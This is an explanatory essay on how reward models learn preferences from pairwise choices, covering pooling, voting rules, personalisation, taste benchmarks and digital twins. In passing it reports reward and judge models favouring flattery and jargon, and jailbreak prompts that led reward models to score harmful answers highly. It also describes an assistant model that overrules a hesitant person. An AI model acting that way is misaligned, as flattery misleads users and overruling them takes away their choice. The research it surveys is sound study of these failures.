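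Only the differences between scores have meaning. Scores of 102.2 and 100 fit the listener's choices as well as 2.2 and 0, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of utility. The comparisons also have to connect the options. If a listener compares jazz albums only with jazz and folk albums only with folk, no number of choices will show which kind of music she prefers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the amount of data needed depends on how well the comparisons connect the options and how decisive the choices are.

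The gap between two options' scores measures how consistently someone chooses one over the other, while the gambles that Ramsey and von Neumann used were meant to measure how strongly she prefers it. A listener who finds jazz slightly better than folk and picks it every time will get a larger gap than one who adores jazz but is sometimes in the mood for folk. Because the first listener always picks jazz, widening her gap always lowers the loss a little, so no finite gap is large enough. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty for large scores, which keeps them finite but does not make them measure strength of feeling.

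### From scores to a language model

Once the reward model is ready, a training algorithm makes the language model's high-scoring answers more probable. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) names proximal policy optimisation as the typical algorithm. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the goal as tilting the original probabilities by the reward. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

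$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty for change.

Suppose a music assistant originally recommended jazz and folk equally often, and its reward model has learned our listener's gap of 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, the assistant will recommend jazz nine times as often as folk, which matches her own choices. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, to one, and she will almost certainly never hear folk again. The record doesn't show whether her folk choices were slips or evenings when she wanted folk, but optimising this strongly amounts to treating them all as slips.

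Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the choices directly, a method called direct preference optimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method still implicitly uses a difference between scores, so it has the same problem when the choices come from different people.

### Two listeners with opposite tastes

Suppose a second listener picks folk over jazz 90 per cent of the time. A model fitted to her choices alone would have a gap of 2.2 in favour of folk. But a pooled model treats everyone's choices as if one person had made them. Jazz wins half of the combined comparisons, so the pooled model's gap is 0, and it predicts a 50 per cent chance that each listener will pick jazz. More choices from the same two people would not move the gap away from 0.

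Both listeners have definite preferences, and numbers represent each listener's preferences well until the developer drops the column that records who made each choice. A personalised model keeps that column but has less data about each person.

Pooling averages how often the two listeners choose each option. With score gaps of 2.2 and −2.2, averaging the gaps themselves would give the same result, 0, but the two methods can differ. Suppose that one listener picks jazz 99 per cent of the time and the other picks it 40 per cent of the time. Their gaps are 4.6 and −0.4, which average to 2.1. Together they pick jazz 69.5 per cent of the time, so the pooled gap is only 0.8, and the first listener's near-certainty counts for much less than it would if the gaps were averaged.

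### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three raters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, as in the earlier example of the boxes of ornaments. The majority preferences then form a cycle, since two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

No set of scores can match these majorities. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A must beat C by four to one. In the actual comparisons, A loses to C by two to one. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the model's best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50 per cent for each pair. Yet each of the three raters has a consistent ranking that a utility function could represent exactly. Scores also cannot match the choices of a single person whose preferences run in a circle, such as one of Tversky's gamblers.

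Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the method finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the real choice frequencies, by a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the developer's choice of pairs can affect the ranking. If the three raters keep the same preferences but compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the best scores put A first, C second and B last. The model then predicts that A will beat C 53 per cent of the time, although two of the three raters prefer C.

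A developer can avoid the problem by generating the pairs artificially. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly if the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a program that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. An answer's score then measures how much more likely the first program is to write it than the second. Such a score may be useful for training a chatbot, but it reflects the difference between the two programs rather than anyone's taste.

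### What an even split can mean

Suppose a woman has chosen each of two albums half the time. She may be indifferent between them, she may be guessing because she has never heard either, or she may know both well and find the choice hard, like the traveller who could not decide between Lisbon and Barcelona. The albums get equal scores in all three cases. But if she is indifferent, we can play either album, and if she is guessing, she needs to hear them first. If the choice is hard, she may want to make it herself.

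More comparisons can help tell these cases apart, as the small-improvement test does, but a single score can't represent what the test reveals. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who, when forced to choose, weighs her criteria a little differently each time. Suppose the traveller does this, and every weight on beauty between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally likely. If she compares three trips, each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores give the following predictions.

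| Comparison | How often she picks the first | What the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon with the small discount, or Lisbon at full price | 100% | 86% |
| Lisbon with the small discount, or Barcelona | 65% | 78% |
| Barcelona, or Lisbon at full price | 50% | 64% |

All three predictions are wrong. The first implies that she would refuse a free discount about one time in seven, but she never does. The discounted trip cannot score far above the full-price trip while both score close to Barcelona.

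Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a person is fully rational but looks error-prone to a machine that models her with one utility function. The apparent errors are largest when her criteria conflict. This matters if the machine also decides when to consult her, because in their model an assistant that treats her as error-prone and is certain of her preferences never leaves a decision to her. It would treat her hesitation over the two cities as a reason to overrule her.

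### How pooling resembles an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model has no information about, such as who the rater is or which instructions she was following. They prove that a pooled model ranks options by their Borda counts if every pair is equally likely to come up and the model can assign any scores. An option's Borda count is the average of its chances of beating each of the others. Ranking by Borda count is also a well-known election rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.

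Suppose five raters compare three albums. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. Album A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. Album B wins only 40 per cent of the votes against A but 100 per cent against C, so its average is 70 per cent. The pooled model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher.

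B may well be the better choice for a party, because everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank A last. But the developer probably did not mean to adopt a voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference" and that the score depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and fitted the model.

Like many voting rules, the Borda count can also reward people for lying. If the three raters who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and C's rises to 50 per cent, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could lie in this way to influence the model a company trains on their answers.

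The same researchers imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs 80 per cent of users 1 unit of utility each and gives the remaining 20 per cent 20 units each. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit it.

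If the students from low-income families gained only 2 units each, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, but that the pooled ranking matches that order when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. They also doubt that strong preferences should always count for more, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

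### Preferences and mistakes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are more likely to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much we could infer about a person's preferences without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits it, because it could be paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the same behaviour.

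Suppose a diner always orders ramen. Perhaps she doesn't care what she eats and orders ramen automatically, or she wants to do exactly what she does, or she hates everything she does and always picks the worst dish on the menu. These explanations are absurd but simple, because each needs only a description of her behaviour and a short rule. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe her tastes and her biases separately. Simplicity doesn't rule out the opposite preferences either, as we saw earlier, because reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call some of these results semi-formal, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

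The Bradley–Terry model can be reversed in the same way. If we changed the sign of every score and assumed that people tend to choose the option with the lower score, we would get exactly the same predictions. Even if we assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, choices do not show how reliably they do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a common version of the model with a parameter for reliability. If we call it $k$, the chance of choosing A over B becomes

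$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(r(B)-r(A))}}.$$

The prediction depends only on the product of $k$ and the gap, so a careful listener with a weak preference for jazz can make the same choices as a careless listener with a strong one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make the mistakes we would expect from someone who uses limited time and memory sensibly. A choice that someone thought about for longer would then be better evidence of what they prefer. This is more plausible than assuming that people's mistakes are random, but it is still an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann say only that observation alone cannot supply such an assumption. They point out that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

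A system can still predict the diner's choices, because all the explanations of her behaviour, including the absurd ones, imply that she will order ramen tomorrow. But they differ on whether she would be glad if someone changed her order, which a developer needs to know if the system is supposed to improve on her own choices.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from its raters' choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether such models give too much weight to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. For jargon, one answer on the benefits of exercise mentioned healthy blood pressure and the other "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and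 the researchers compared the majority's preference with those of four reward models, all trained on the same data.

On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's choices (0.36). The model's preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases across all the features, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. With only three judges for each pair, the majority is a noisy standard, so some of these conflicts may not be model errors.

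When the researchers asked three commercial models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to judge the pairs directly, the models preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Despite the paper's title, the reward models did not favour flattery more than people did. The models strongly preferred lists, but so did most people, and the reward models conflicted with the majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs.

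Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the models turned small imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

Some exaggeration comes from how people use scores. Suppose that two answers are equally good, but one is a list, and lists win 65.5 per cent of such comparisons. The best-fitting gap between their scores is about 0.64, which correctly predicts how often raters choose the list. But a program that picks the higher-scoring answer will pick the list every time. Training a language model on the scores has a similar effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.64 means that training multiplies the odds of the list over the other answer by about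 600.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to exaggerate one of the features and trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer. The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. It fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The researchers explain that the models had not overvalued those two features, so the training overcorrected. This repair therefore requires knowing which features a model overvalues. It also assumes that the majority is right, and would be a mistake for a reader who likes long answers full of technical terms.

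### What it costs to repair the single score

The simplest change would be to let raters say that two options are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues consider today's procedure flawed from the start because it usually doesn't allow this answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues let most of their raters answer "Tie" if they saw no difference, but that answer doesn't fit the traveller, who sees plenty of difference between Lisbon and Barcelona.

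People could still answer "incomparable" for different reasons, the traveller because her criteria conflict and the coffee drinker because she cannot taste a difference of 30 grains of sugar. Benavoli and colleagues count only the traveller's case as true incomparability. The developer would need to ask further questions to tell the two apart, and raters in a hurry might choose "incomparable" to avoid thinking. The answer also doesn't show which option a person leans towards. The traveller leaned towards discounted Lisbon when forced to choose, which we would not have learned if she had called the trips incomparable every time.

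Another repair is to give each option a range of possible scores with a probability for each, which is what Siththaranjan and colleagues mean by distributional preference learning. In one version, every option has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the chance of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. A wide spread is a sign that something hidden affects people's choices.

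They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model had no information about which instruction applied. With the bell-curve version, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness data, 77 per cent with only the harmlessness data, and 53 per cent with both. The drop to 53 per cent showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two instructions.

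The researchers also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The researchers then used another version of the method, which gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. They judged each answer by the low end of its range, so that an answer scored well only if it looked good under almost any hidden context. The figure fell to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The improvement came from using the low end, since without it the same model scored the harmful answer higher for 32.1 per cent of the prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model.

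Such caution is less appealing in matters of taste. An album that half of listeners love and half hate would score below one everybody finds tolerable. We also can't tell from the spread who loves it. For our two listeners, jazz and folk would still have the same average, and the prediction would still be 50 per cent. An even split between two options fits any spread, so the model has to learn the spread from comparisons with other options. The bell-curve version also cannot represent a circle of majorities, because the option with the higher average always has the better chance of winning.

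A developer who wants to represent circular preferences can give up scores. A pairwise model takes two options at once and outputs the chance that a person would choose the first. It can predict 67 per cent for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. But these predictions don't determine which option is best, and the developer still has to decide what to train the language model to do. Averaging each option's chances of winning would bring back the Borda count. The developer could instead look for a mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. In this case, that means offering A, B and C equally often.

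A pairwise model also needs a prediction for every pair, rather than just a score for every answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that any way of representing preferences involves a trade-off between how much it can express and how compact it is, and they think a good replacement for utility functions should stay compact. Giving up scores doesn't remove the biases either, since the commercial models that favoured flattery compared two answers directly, without scoring either one.

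Benavoli and colleagues prefer to learn several utility functions at once. A person then rejects an option only if another is better according to all of them. We represented the traveller's preferences in the same way, with two numbers for each trip. In a simulation, they gave an imaginary person two hidden utility functions and recorded 100 of her choices among 60 options. A program recovered both functions, except for differences that would not have affected her choices. Each option in this simulation was a single number, so learning utility functions for poems or chatbot answers would take far more data.

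The method also works best on one person's choices. If a developer applied it to the pooled choices of our two listeners, one function could rank jazz higher while the other ranked folk higher. The model would then treat jazz and folk as incomparable, although each listener can easily choose between them.

Several utility functions are harder to estimate than one, and Benavoli and colleagues expect an assistant using them to be less certain and to leave decisions to the person more often. The traveller might welcome that when choosing a city, but she would probably find it tiresome to be asked about every restaurant as well.

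## How well models predict one person's taste and values

A pooled model gives each of our two listeners a 50 per cent chance of picking jazz, although each picks her favourite 90 per cent of the time. Training a separate model for each listener could correct this, but few people would answer enough questions. A personalised model therefore learns most of its parameters from everybody's choices and only a few from each person's own.

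### Shared features and personal weights

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from recommendation services. A table of scores from a thousand listeners for a thousand songs has a million cells, most of them blank because nobody has rated more than a few songs. But if the songs differ in only two ways that matter to listeners, we can fill in the whole table from two numbers for each song and two weights for each listener, or 4,000 numbers in all. Mathematicians say that such a table has low rank.

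A music service can list its songs, but nobody can list every answer that a chatbot might write, so Bose and colleagues compute the features from the text. Their reward model outputs several numbers instead of one, and a person's score for an answer $y$ is her own weighted average of them:

$$r_{\text{person}}(y) = w_1 R_1(y) + w_2 R_2(y) + \dots + w_B R_B(y),$$

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The developer first fits the features $R$ and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry model. When a new person arrives, the developer keeps the features as they are and fits only her weights.

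A small example shows why a few answers can be enough. Suppose viewers judge films only on humour and suspense, and one viewer puts weight $w$ on humour and $1-w$ on suspense. If one film is funnier by $h$ points and the other is more suspenseful by $s$ points, she prefers the funnier one when $w$ is greater than $s/(h+s)$. We ask her about three pairs of films.

| Lead in humour | Lead in suspense | She prefers the funnier film if $w$ is above | Her choice | Possible values of $w$ |
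|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | Funnier | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.75 | More suspenseful | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.625 | Funnier | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Each answer halves the range of possible values for $w$, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. That settles almost every comparison among a thousand films, whereas ranking a thousand songs with no shared features takes roughly 8,500 comparisons. Real viewers contradict themselves, so the developer would have to ask more than ten questions. The number of questions also grows with the number of features, but it doesn't depend on the number of films.

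Suppose she also loves films set by the sea. If two films are equally funny and suspenseful, but one is set in a harbour and the other in an office, the model gives them the same score whatever her weights are. Worse, if she picks a seaside comedy over an inland thriller, the model will raise her weight on humour and start recommending comedies set in offices. More answers from her can't correct this, because they change only the weights. The model learns its features from many people's choices, and if few viewers care about the sea, a feature for it would hardly improve the overall fit.

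The rule against negative weights excludes some tastes. If one film scores higher than another on every feature, the model predicts that every viewer will prefer it. A viewer who can't stand jokes will therefore get bad predictions unless one of the features gives serious films higher scores. Bose and colleagues criticise methods that sort people by demographics or personality, because people in the same group still differ. Their method avoids such groups, but it assumes that everyone's taste is a mixture of the same components.

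### A code for each person

Another approach infers a short description of a person from her past choices. Poddar and colleagues introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). A network called an encoder takes several pairs of answers, each marked with the one she chose, and outputs a short list of numbers, called her code here. The reward model uses her code when it scores an answer, so the same answer can get different scores for different people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) explains that the encoder outputs an average and a variance for the code, and that the variance can represent how uncertain the model is about her.

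This is more flexible than a weighted average, because the reward model could learn, for instance, that people with certain codes like humour in short films and hate it in long ones. Bose and colleagues say that such methods need a lot of data from each person and do poorly with newcomers, although they are comparing these methods with their own.

The codes can also stop carrying any information. To prevent overfitting, the training penalises codes that stray far from a common distribution. If the reward model can predict most choices nearly as well without the codes, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to give everyone much the same code. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) plots cases in which people with different types of preference ended up with indistinguishable codes. The prediction for our two listeners would then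 be back at 50 per cent, even though the developer had kept the column that records who made each choice.

### Leaning on the group

Even a model with very few personal parameters can go wrong when someone has answered only one or two questions. Suppose that listeners give songs 60 out of 100 on average, and a new listener gives her first song 80. She may be a generous rater, or she may happen to love that song. Statisticians handle this by "shrinking" her estimate towards the group's:

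$$\text{estimate} = \omega \cdot \text{her average} + (1-\omega)\cdot \text{group average}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of people's true averages, and $V$ is the variance that chance adds to her own average. $V$ falls as she rates more songs. If $\tau^2$ is 100 and $V$ is 400 after one rating, then $\omega$ is 0.2 and her estimate is 64. If her average is still 80 after four ratings, $V$ has fallen to 100 and her estimate is 70. If it is still 80 after sixteen ratings, her estimate is 76.

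Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for some unusual people. If this listener's true average is 80, the method will keep underestimating it until she has rated a great many songs. For someone whose true average is 60, the estimate is nearly right from the start.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses shrinkage to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. The study covered 1,394 people who had each rated at least six chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it fitted two numbers to each person, one for how high their ratings were overall and one for how much they spread out. With one correction for everybody, the typical error on new ratings was 25.5 points. A separate correction for each person reduced it to 23.7, and shrinking those corrections towards the group's reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6 per cent lower than with the single correction. Grouping people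 by age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency would not have replaced the individual corrections. Only gender had a reliable relationship with the fitted numbers, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in people's overall level.

But the model was no better at predicting which of two answers a person preferred, with an accuracy of 68.34 per cent both before and after the correction. Raj points out that this was inevitable, because raising or stretching someone's scores leaves them in the same order. Part of the improvement in rating error appeared even when he shuffled the reward model's scores at random, since knowing that someone is a generous rater helps predict her rating of any answer. A smaller error on a rating scale therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about a person's taste.

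*PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) predicts which retouched portraits an individual will prefer. Twenty-five volunteers each ranked three professional retouchings of 1,000 portraits. The researchers, some of whom work for the photo-editing company Meitu, built a model that adds together a score that is the same for everyone, an adjustment for people with similar taste, and a small personal adjustment, which is shrunk more when the person has given fewer rankings. They tested the model on new people and portraits, using a few rankings from each person to fit the personal adjustment. It correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of the pairwise choices, compared with 58.1 per cent for PickScore, the best ready-made scorer.

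Part of that difference comes from training data rather than personalisation, because the new model had also trained on other volunteers' rankings of retouched portraits and PickScore had not. The volunteers also ranked the portraits under five aesthetic styles. If the researchers assigned those styles, the model could identify a volunteer's style from a few rankings, which is easier than learning a taste nobody has described in advance. On a different benchmark of individual preferences, by Ma and colleagues, the best reward models reached 75.9 per cent, according to Raj.

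### Two panels of designers

Designers see many aspects of a design at once, and they often disagree. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study from the companies Lica World and Contra, measured how much they disagree. The researchers paid ten professional designers to compare posters, logos, flyers and other designs made by four image generators. One panel of five judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and how accurately each design followed the written brief in its colours, layout and text. For each of these nine criteria, the panel compared the four designs for each of 80 briefs, two at a time.

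We calculate from the published vote shares that two designers on the same panel chose the same design about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They agreed most about whether the text was right and least about colour harmony, on which they barely had the joint verdict that Hume hoped practised critics would give. Zhu and colleagues ran the same calculation on older data and found that the designers agreed about as much as ordinary people agree about sushi and films.

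The researchers then tested whether six language models that accept images and three image-scoring programs, all ready-made, chose the same design as the majority of the panel. The best of the nine, a scorer trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, agreed with the majority 54.3 per cent of the time, and the worst did no better than chance. A small model trained on the designers' own choices reached 58.3 per cent when it scored each design separately and 61.1 per cent when it processed both together. Part of that last gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several versions and reported the best.

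They compare this with a single-rater ceiling of 74.1 per cent, which measures how well one designer predicts the panel's majority. That would leave the model 13 points short of a human. They describe the ceiling as one designer's agreement with the other four, but their formula also counts her own vote in the majority she is supposed to predict. The table shows the results if we leave out her vote and count a tie among the other four as half right.

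| Panel's vote | Share of pairs | Agreement, own vote counted | Agreement with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74% | 60% |

The difference comes from the close votes. When the panel splits three to two, each designer in the majority has two colleagues who agree with her and two who disagree, while each designer in the minority has one who agrees and three who disagree. Five people voting by coin toss would score 69 per cent on average by the published formula and 50 per cent by the corrected one.

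So the trained model, at 61.1 per cent, was probably about as good as a designer at predicting the other designers. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because the model was predicting the majority of five designers, which is a slightly steadier target than the majority of four. A model that learned what the designers have in common could do better than any one designer, because each designer's vote also reflects her own peculiarities. This model could plainly improve, since it agreed with the panel only 65.3 per cent of the time even when all five designers had made the same choice. Some unanimous votes are due to chance, but five people choosing at random would all agree only about 6 per cent of the time.

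A model that matched the majority perfectly could still predict an individual badly. On each panel, one designer disagreed with the others far more than anyone else did. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such designers less weight or having someone judge the designs again. That makes sense if the aim is to predict the panel. But the designer may be careless, or may have a consistent taste that the others don't share. Showing the designer the same pairs again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two. If the choices stay the same, a personalised model could learn them, and giving them less weight would discard the data that model needs.

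The researchers also argue that the panels did not contain factions with opposite tastes, which would mean that a pooled model is right for this data. They base this on the finding that majority preferences formed cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) less often than they would if the designers had voted at random. But a panel with two factions can also avoid cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the majority always matches the ranking of the three, so no cycle appears.

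### How to get a good score without judging anything

Ready-made systems look nearly useless in *TASTE* but almost perfect in some other tests. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe TasteBench, which their company, Chance AI, built to test good taste. Three human experts compared 250 pairs of images, brand designs, book materials and technical designs. The right answer for each pair is the item most of them thought was better made. Five current models agreed with the experts 94.8 to 97.2 per cent of the time.

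The researchers then tested some methods that involve no judgment. A program that always chose the first item in the original files scored 95.6 per cent, because whoever assembled the pairs had usually put the better item first. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same score. A program that looked for telltale words in the file names scored 91.2 per cent, and tossing a coin scored 50 per cent.

The order did not help the five models, because the researchers shuffled the sides before testing them. The pairs were too easy, and the experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250. All five models got every pair right in books, brands and technology. Wu and colleagues treat these perfect scores as a sign that the test did not measure anything in those categories. The models differed only on the images, where they scored from about 84 to 91 per cent. Their scores fell to between 67.5 and 82.5 per cent on a harder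 set of images, but the researchers had chosen those images partly because the models got them wrong.

Qwen3-VL-8B's choices matched the experts' on 94.8 per cent of the pairs in TasteBench and the designers' on 53.9 per cent in *TASTE*. Much of that gap must come from the pairs, since the model was the same. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how often people agreed with each other about the same pairs.

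Some models also favour one side, whatever is on it. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the two designs, the six language models stuck to the same side in 44 to 87 per cent of the pairs. The researchers counted those answers as half right. In the pairs where a model chose the same design both times, it agreed with the majority 55 to 66 per cent of the time, so the models had learned something about what designers like. Tests of personal taste need the same precautions. If an app always shows a listener's favourite singer at the top of the screen, a model may predict her choices well just by picking whatever is at the top.

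### Writing that divides its readers

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as requests for a poem or a motto, have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 such questions from real conversations. For 50 of them, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. The resulting 31,250 judgments are enough to show where readers disagree as well as what they think on average.

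The researchers compared people's average ratings of answers with three kinds of machine score: the probability that each of 56 language models assigned to an answer, the scores from six highly ranked reward models, and the ratings that four language models gave when asked. All three kinds of score matched people's ratings less closely when people disagreed about an answer, and also among answers that people rated about equally. Both results held for ratings of single answers and for comparisons between two.

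Some of this would happen even with a good model. When the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality, chance accounts for more of the difference between their ratings, so any score will follow those ratings less closely. The researchers' stronger point is that when readers like two poems equally on average but the reward model scores one much higher, training on those scores will push the language model towards that one.

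The study also did not test whether models can predict individuals, because it compared every score with an average. Suppose 13 people give a poem 1 out of 5 and 12 people give it 5. The average is 2.9, so a model that outputs 2.9 predicts the average correctly but is about two points off for every reader. A poem that all 25 readers rated 3 would have nearly the same average.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar the models' own answers are. They had 25 models answer 100 questions 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety, and used a program to rate how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. With another text-generation method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs of answers were still above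 0.8.

When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their 1,250 answers said that time is a river, and a smaller group said it is a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word. Answers to different questions, used as a baseline, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. This baseline exaggerates how alike the models are, because any two metaphors about time will have something in common. It would have been fairer to compare the models' answers with 50 people's answers to the same question.

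This sameness limits what personalisation can do. A personalised reward model can pick the answer a reader will like best, but if all the candidates compare time to a river, a reader who is tired of rivers gains very little. The sameness also makes her taste harder to learn, because she never gets to choose anything else.

### Digital twins

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would. Developers usually put the person's earlier answers, or a transcript of an interview with her, into the model's instructions rather than training it on her data. Digital twins have attracted a lot of investment because market researchers could question them instead of people.

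The early results were encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports on a study that made twins from interviews and divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. A score of 1 would mean that the twin matched the person's answers as well as the person did. Twins scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes, and 0.86 when the person's survey answers were added. The score in economic games was 0.66. But twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74 on the attitude survey.

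Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a much larger test with digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the full range of the answer scale. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each question.

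| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not reliably improve accuracy over the demographic facts alone. They did improve the correlation, but at 0.2 it is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also found that the twins' answers varied less than real people's and reflected stereotypes.

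A model can have high accuracy even if it can't tell any two people apart. Suppose half of a group answer 3 on a seven-point scale and the other half answer 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is always one point off, so its accuracy is 0.83. A model that predicts 2 for the first half and 6 for the second has the same accuracy even though it sorts everyone correctly, so only correlation distinguishes the two models.

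The correlation can also mislead if researchers calculate it across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. The interview study compared each person's answers with her twin's in this way, and reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did. But nearly everybody disapproves more strongly of burglary than of littering, and the answers of a twin that reflects this will correlate well with almost anyone's.

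Other tests need the same caution. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered survey questions for a worker only if it was more than 75 per cent confident, and left the rest to her. It answered about half of them, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers call this a high degree of accuracy, but our model that answers 4 for everyone did about as well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models that had read a person's writing could fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. It separately tested them on people who scored unusually high or low on a trait, for whom guessing the average fails. Most models gave answers close to those they would have given for anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

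### Inconsistent people and mistaken models

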